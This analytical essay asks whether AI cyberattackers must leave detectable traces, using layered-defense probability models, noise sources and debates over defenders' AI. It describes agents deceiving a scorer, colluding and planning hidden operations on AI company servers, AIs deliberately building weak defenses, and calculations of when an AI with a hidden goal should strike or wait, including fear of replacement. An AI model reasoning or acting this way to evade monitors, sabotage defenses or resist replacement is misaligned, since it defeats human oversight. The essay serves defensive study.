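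Until someone runs such a test, the belief that agents are noisier than skilled people is an assumption, though a plausible one for the agents tested so far. Mittelsteadt and colleagues assume the opposite about future agents, which they expect to stay below the thresholds that trigger alerts and to blend in with the legitimate agents on a company's network. But they write that knowledge of how attacking agents behave is "almost entirely lacking".

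## Would a more capable AI attacker still have to make noise?

Scans and failed password guesses gave away many of the AI agents tested so far, and more capable agents would probably fail less often. Future agents can't be tested yet, so forecasts rely on mathematical models, the behavior of today's agents, and what any intruder has to do to reach a goal. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has worked out one such mathematical model in detail.

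### A hundred thousand attackers who learn

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguished two ways layers can protect a network. A blockade has enough barriers that no attacker gets past all of them. In a delay strategy, each barrier slows the attacker so that defenders have time to find and remove the intruder, even if the attacker could eventually get past every one. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) asked how well both would work if AI let attackers launch enormous numbers of attacks that differ from one another. Worms, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, rarely pose this problem because every copy uses the same method, so a defense that stops one usually stops them all.

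In the blockade model, each of *n* layers fails against a given attack with probability *p*. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one of *N* attacks gets through all of them is

1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

If a defense has ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attackers gets through all ten is about 0.1%. Each additional layer of the same quality more than doubles the number of attacks the defender can withstand at the same risk.

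The delay model replaces *p* with a race between attacker and defender. If an attacker needs as long to pass a layer as the defender needs, on average, to find the attacker there, about 20 layers keep the chance that any of a million attacks succeeds at 0.1%, and about 35 layers do the same for a trillion attacks. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, the defender needs twice as many layers. Lohn doesn't predict which side AI will speed up more. Many steps of an attack are already automatic or have to wait for a person to open an email, and defenders can add delays, for example by requiring approval for risky actions.

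Lohn's third model is the most relevant to noise, because its attackers learn. Once an attacker has broken a layer, it stays broken for that attacker. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before passing a layer. Each failure carries a probability *d* of detection, so Lohn puts the chance of passing all *n* layers undetected at

(1 − *d*)^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

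In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Each layer takes an average of 20 tries to break, and the defender detects 5% of failed tries. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is less than 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the tries per layer or the detection rate lowers that chance to about one in 100 million. Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on this result to argue that detection is what makes layered defense workable against advanced agents.

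However, the formula is flawed because it uses the average number of failures, 285 in this example, for every attacker. Among 100,000 attackers, some will be lucky and fail far less often, and they are the most likely to get through.

### What luck does to the numbers

A smaller example, which is not Lohn's and uses invented numbers, takes luck into account. Each try passes a layer with chance *q*, and each failure leads to eviction with chance *d*. An attacker who fails without being evicted simply tries again, so the chance of eventually passing the layer is

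*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

The table gives the chance of passing five such layers.

| Chance that a try succeeds | Chance that a failure leads to eviction | Chance of passing all five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 44% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |

Without detection, the layers only delay the attacker. If each failed try carries a 10% chance of eviction, the layers stop 96% of attackers who succeed on one try in ten, but only 38% of those who succeed on one try in two. A more skilled attacker both gets through sooner and gives the defender fewer failures to notice.

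A large number of attackers can make up for a lack of skill. If 100 independent attackers each have a 4% chance, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. If they came one after another, the defender would evict about 24 on average before one got through. Such a campaign would be very noisy and would still succeed, unless the defender used what it learned from the early evictions to repair the layers.

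With the same correction, a single attacker's chance of passing the 15 layers in Lohn's example is about 1 in 22,000, not 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%. Doubling the number of layers to 30 lowers that chance to 0.02%, which still supports Lohn's main conclusion that a moderate number of extra layers can offset an enormous number of attackers. But the three improvements are no longer interchangeable, because doubling the detection rate instead leaves a risk of about 1.2%.

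Both calculations are valid only if layers fail independently, and real layers often don't. The SolarWinds update carried intruders past several protections at once, and OpenAI's agents used one shared server to defeat two protections. The attackers may not be independent either. A hundred copies of one AI model would probably share many ideas and mistakes, so they would be equivalent to fewer than 100 separate attackers.

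Lohn also assumes that discovering an attacker lets the defender repair every broken layer. OpenAI's responders repaired their server in July, and an agent got through it again less than two days after the server went back online. On the other hand, the model doesn't account for how changing one stolen password also shuts out any other attacker who has it.

Lohn has also warned that layered defense was breaking down against adaptive attackers working on a large scale, in an op-ed summarized in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). The model allows for this if AI raises the success rate of each try faster than defenders add layers or improve detection. But a later version of *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) still concludes that layered defenses have some prospect of holding.

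### Four sources of noise

In these models only failures make noise, so an attacker who never failed would never be noticed. Real intruders make noise for at least four reasons: they don't know the target, they make mistakes, they hurry or take many actions, and some of their effects are inherently visible. Greater capability would reduce the noise from some of these causes much more than from others.

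An intruder who doesn't know where the valuable files are has to look for them. A more capable AI could learn more before connecting to the network, by studying manuals, buying the same equipment and rehearsing on a private copy. Suppose rehearsal lets the attacker in the five-layer example pass three of the layers on the first try. If each try at the other two still has a 10% chance of success, and each failure a 10% risk of eviction, the chance of passing all five rises from 4% to 28%.

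But an attacker can rehearse only against what it can copy, and it can't copy an organization's normal activity from outside. Intelligence helps an attacker guess a password that a person made up, but it hardly helps with a long random one. At the Monterrey water utility, Claude researched the right product and still failed because the password was not on its lists. Defenders can preserve this source of noise by relying on facts that are random, private and often changed, such as which of 600 service accounts is a decoy.

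Once inside, a capable intruder can learn a lot quietly. Volt Typhoon's operators read login records and saved connections instead of scanning the network. A more capable AI might need to open fewer such files to work out a network's layout.

**Mistakes** are the source of noise that will probably fade the most. *StealthBench* (2026), a test of how stealthily AI agents attack, reports that current agents systematically ignore stealth. They concentrate on finding a flaw and writing it up, and neglect precautions that a skilled human tester would routinely take. The paper recommends that defenders monitor for these lapses. But developers of attack agents can also use the test's stealth scores to make their agents stealthier, so these signals may not last.

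In the robot experiment by Anand and Pappas, the AI saboteur's instructions described the detectors, their thresholds and the number of alarms it was allowed to cause. It was still far noisier than a script that did similar damage, so the extra noise came from poor discipline rather than the task. A better model could presumably learn to be as quiet as the script. But the study also derives a limit on the damage an attacker can do while remaining stealthy, which helps defenders because even a skilled attacker must cause more alarms to exceed it. The limit applies to robots with known detectors, and nobody has derived a similar one for a company network.

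Zero-days reduce mistakes too, since one reliable way in can replace hundreds of failed tries. Claude Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examined about 15 benchmarks and other public evidence, and found a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. A zero-day may leave no trace that a defender would recognize. If the flaw is in the security software, an intruder might stop the software from recording the attack.

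A zero-day doesn't tell the intruder where to go next, though. The suspected Chinese spies who broke into Barracuda's appliances had one, and the company still discovered them, although it took seven months. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose when it announced Mythos Preview.

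**Haste and volume.** The agent that made more than 80,000 password guesses in one test had only an afternoon to take over a network. With a year, it could have made a few guesses a day. A capable AI might also need to move less data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to analyze stolen files inside the victim's network and send out only what is valuable. They cite SparkCat, phone malware that searched photo galleries and sent out only pictures containing recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.

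An AI can work slowly more easily than a person, who has to be paid and may be reassigned. But working slowly still limits what the attacker can do. An agent that takes ten actions a day can't respond quickly when an administrator changes the passwords, and it may finish its work after the information has lost its value.

Unlike human attackers, AI attackers also need computing power to run the model. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that connections to the few companies that host the leading models are the most reliable place to look. They gave little weight to inhuman speed as a sign, because an AI can easily slow down.

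In 2025, Google's researchers documented malware called PROMPTFLUX. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how one variant instructs Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. The changing code makes fingerprints from earlier attacks useless, but defenders can look for the hourly connections to an AI service. This works only where such connections are unusual, so it helps little in an office where many people use AI assistants. If the model runs on the attacker's own machines, the victim can see only the resulting commands.

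**Some effects are visible by nature.** Even a very skilled attacker can't hide a blackout from the people it affects. An attacker can delay such effects or disguise their cause, as Stuxnet did by replaying normal readings to the operators. These effects will be the hardest for a more capable attacker to avoid, but they often help the defender least, because the visible effect may be the harm itself. They help most when something visible has to happen before the harm, as when Triton's tampering tripped the safety system. A spy may not need to cause any visible effect, since reading a mailbox adds at most a line to a log.

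### Why the gap might grow

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think "a significant detection gap" between conventional and AI-run attacks is likely. They point out that detection depends on repetition, since security companies recognize hacking groups by their reused tools and their operators' habits. An AI agent can write new code for each victim and vary its methods, so it may never repeat an action often enough for anyone to learn the pattern.

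The argument is strong against rules that look for known attacks, but weaker against rules that look for departures from normal work. An agent that changes its methods every hour is hard to link to earlier attacks, but it also looks less like an administrator who runs the same commands every day. To escape both kinds of rule, it would have to differ from past intruders while resembling the target company's staff. That is possible, but it leaves the agent much less room to vary its methods.

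Companies' own AI agents may make the second requirement easier to meet. CFR's *Scaling Intelligence* points out that software accounts now substantially outnumber human ones, although access controls were designed on the assumption that an identity is a person. A company's legitimate agents may work at night, try unfamiliar tools and read thousands of files in an hour. A hostile agent could then be as noisy as today's and still go unnoticed, because legitimate activity would be noisier too.

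An authorized agent can also be the attacker. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* distinguishes between an outsider planting instructions that redirect the agent and the agent turning to hacking by itself. In both cases, the company has already given the agent an account and a reason to be on the network, so it doesn't have to get past the border defenses or make the noise of breaking in. It still makes noise if it needs something beyond its permissions, which is a reason to give it few permissions.

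Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent IDs to help tell legitimate agents from others. Each agent would carry a lasting digital credential that names its operator, the model it runs on and what it may do, and a registry would confirm these details. An agent without an ID, or one that exceeded its declared permissions, would deserve attention. They suggest starting with critical infrastructure, whose operators could refuse to deal with unidentified agents.

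An ID can't show that someone has hijacked an agent. Agents that attackers run on their own machines will mostly have no ID, but a missing ID means little if only a few legitimate agents carry one. The scheme could still cut false alarms considerably once most agents take part.

AI companies may also become less able to detect attacks. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the September 2025 campaign only because the attackers used its platform. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the task of writing malicious code between two models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked alone. The models are old, but the method doesn't depend on their weaknesses.

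These arguments make a widening gap plausible, especially for attackers who want information and can wait. They don't show that such attackers would leave no traces. Most of the predicted gap is between an attacker leaving a trace and a defender recognizing it as an attack, and defenders can still act to narrow that part.

### Who would do the noticing?

Defenders will have better AI too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, centers his critique of "AI 2027" on this point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the world and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve.

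Buterin expects defense to win in the long run on computer networks. If only an attacker has a superhuman tool for finding flaws, the attacker will find many. Once such tools are widely available, developers can run them before releasing their software. Some flaws would remain, because people's intentions are complicated and nobody will bother to perfect unimportant software. But the code that protects something vital could become nearly free of flaws.

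Buterin is mainly arguing for hardening, and he discusses alarms only in connection with biological weapons. But hardening can also indirectly make attackers easier to detect. An attacker who can't find a flaw has to steal a password, deceive an employee or misuse an authorized agent, and someone may notice if the attempt fails. In the five-layer example, if someone acts on a tenth of the failures, hardening that lowers the success rate of each try from 50% to 10% cuts the attacker's overall chance of success from 62% to 4%.

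Buterin's case depends on several conditions, including that the leading AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once and does not already control the authorities in charge of physical security. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, doubts that such conditions would hold. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he agrees that more time would help defenders, but expects power to be concentrated in very few companies by then. He argues that the defenders' AI would probably lose if it were six months behind, and might not be on their side if it came from the same company as the attacker.

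Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag would matter less, since building defenses and taking over the world would both require years of physical work. Abram Demski said the AIs asked to build the defenses might build them badly on purpose. Davidson thought people might catch them by asking human experts for the best ideas and checking whether the AIs had left any out. Kokotajlo replied that experts would disagree about which ideas were best, so an omission would prove nothing.

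That exchange describes Axelsson's base-rate problem in another setting. Poor work usually has an innocent explanation, so deliberately poor work by an AI may be the quietest form of attack. If the AI that reads a company's alerts is a copy of the AI attacking it, the two may share blind spots, or even a goal, and the alert reader no longer counts as an independent layer. A defender would do better to use a different model, ideally from another developer, and to have people check a sample of its decisions.

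Buterin is wary of relying on surveillance for a related reason: a powerful AI could take over a central monitoring system and use it to attack. He would rather make each target harder to hurt. Kokotajlo replies that hardening every target isn't always feasible, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armor. Both points apply to networks. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and although OpenAI reports no attempt to blind it, a more determined attacker would surely try.

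Others disagree about how much defenders' AI can achieve. An article in War on the Rocks argues that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI won't close the gap, because a defender has to find and fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. This is the defender's dilemma, and Bejtlich's answer still applies once the intruder is inside.

Decoys may work better against AI than against people. SANS reports that security specialist Ismael Valenzuela considers autonomous agents fast but fragile, because developers train them to trust what they find around them. A single fake clue could derail a whole automated attack. This fits the behavior of the small models that tried every key they found. His argument is less convincing as a forecast, since an agent that can reason about its surroundings can also learn to doubt them. But doubt can also slow an attacker down, as it seems to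 have done in the Tularosa experiment.

Defenders' most durable advantage is probably that their physical systems are unfamiliar to attackers. A much better AI could build a more accurate simulation of a plant from stolen documents, but the documents don't record every worn valve and improvised repair. It would eventually have to test the simulation against the real plant, where defenders might detect it. This only helps defenders whose physical equipment an attacker needs to manipulate, and most victims of cyberattacks are targeted for their data.

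### A reading of the July attack

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face for METR, wrote in August 2026 that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating by single agents that was publicly known six months earlier. In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would first set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers and weaken the systems meant to find it. They would then recruit newer models as the company trained them. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of setting up a lasting hidden operation within another six months.

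Cotra argues that the agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have been much sneakier if they had tried to fool human investigators, and that the next group may not leave such a clear warning.

The premise is well supported, since the agents discussed their deceptions openly, but the word "easily" is harder to accept. The disguised commands that investigators found were small trials, and in the robot experiment, telling an AI to be discreet did not make it discreet. The agents' strength also came from cooperation, which took more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. To stay hidden, a group would have to send far fewer messages or conceal them, and either would probably slow it down.

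A hidden operation would also use computing power that somebody pays for, and Bollinger and colleagues list billing anomalies among the traces of an AI outside human control. But at an AI company, thousands of legitimate experiments use the same machines, so a few more may not stand out. OpenAI's staff missed agents that crashed one of its servers and wrote to each other in plain language, so it would be rash to count on the company noticing agents that did neither. Cotra's case for expecting quieter agents is therefore stronger than the case for expecting them by any particular date.

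### Would hardening make an AI act too early?

Some hope that hardening could help even against an AI that would eventually be able to defeat it. If the AI sees its chances shrinking, it might attack before it is ready, fail, and reveal itself. This requires the AI to have a reason to hurry, which hardening alone doesn't provide.

Suppose an AI with a hidden goal has a 10% chance of success if it acts today and a 60% chance if it waits a year and becomes more capable. Waiting is better unless the risk of losing its opportunity during that year is above 83%. If hardening lowers the two chances to 1% and 30%, waiting is better unless that risk is above 97%. Hardening that stops weak attackers more reliably than strong ones therefore gives such an AI more reason to wait.

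The result is different if the hardening hasn't happened yet. If the AI has a 10% chance of success today but expects only 5% next year, it should act now even if nothing else threatens it. This may be why attackers rushed to break into Exchange servers in 2021, when a fix was on its way. A defender who announces improvements long in advance may therefore provoke an early attack. That would be risky, because in this example an early attack has a 10% chance of succeeding.

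Fear of replacement could create a similar deadline. AI companies release new models every few months, so a model might expect to lose its chance soon if its successor won't share its goals. But this doesn't apply if the model expects to win its successors over, as in Cotra's scenario. An agent has less reason to hurry when it works for a group, and the agents in July already did this to a small degree. Their projects outlasted any single agent's run, and Cotra reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the rest.

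Fear of discovery seems the more promising source of pressure to act early. Eli Lifland, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, pointed out that a deceptive AI would have to keep people from finding a reliable way to test its goals, which could be a serious constraint if it were only somewhat smarter than they are. Steady progress on such tests would make waiting riskier, but the risk would have to be high. In the example without hardening, the AI should act early only if its risk of discovery is at least about 14% every month.

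Buterin also expects a strong defense to deter attacks. An AI that already has a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it may never attack if the attempt is likely to fail, even partly. That would be a good outcome, but it is the opposite of acting too early, and a defender who sees no alerts can't tell whether an AI is harmless, deterred or waiting.

No publicly known AI has timed an attack in this way, so the evidence comes from human attackers. Volt Typhoon's operators, who apparently have no need to act before a crisis, have stayed in some networks for at least five years. Hardening a network gives such an intruder more to study while it waits. Detection makes waiting risky, because the intruder has to keep renewing its access and may be noticed when it does.
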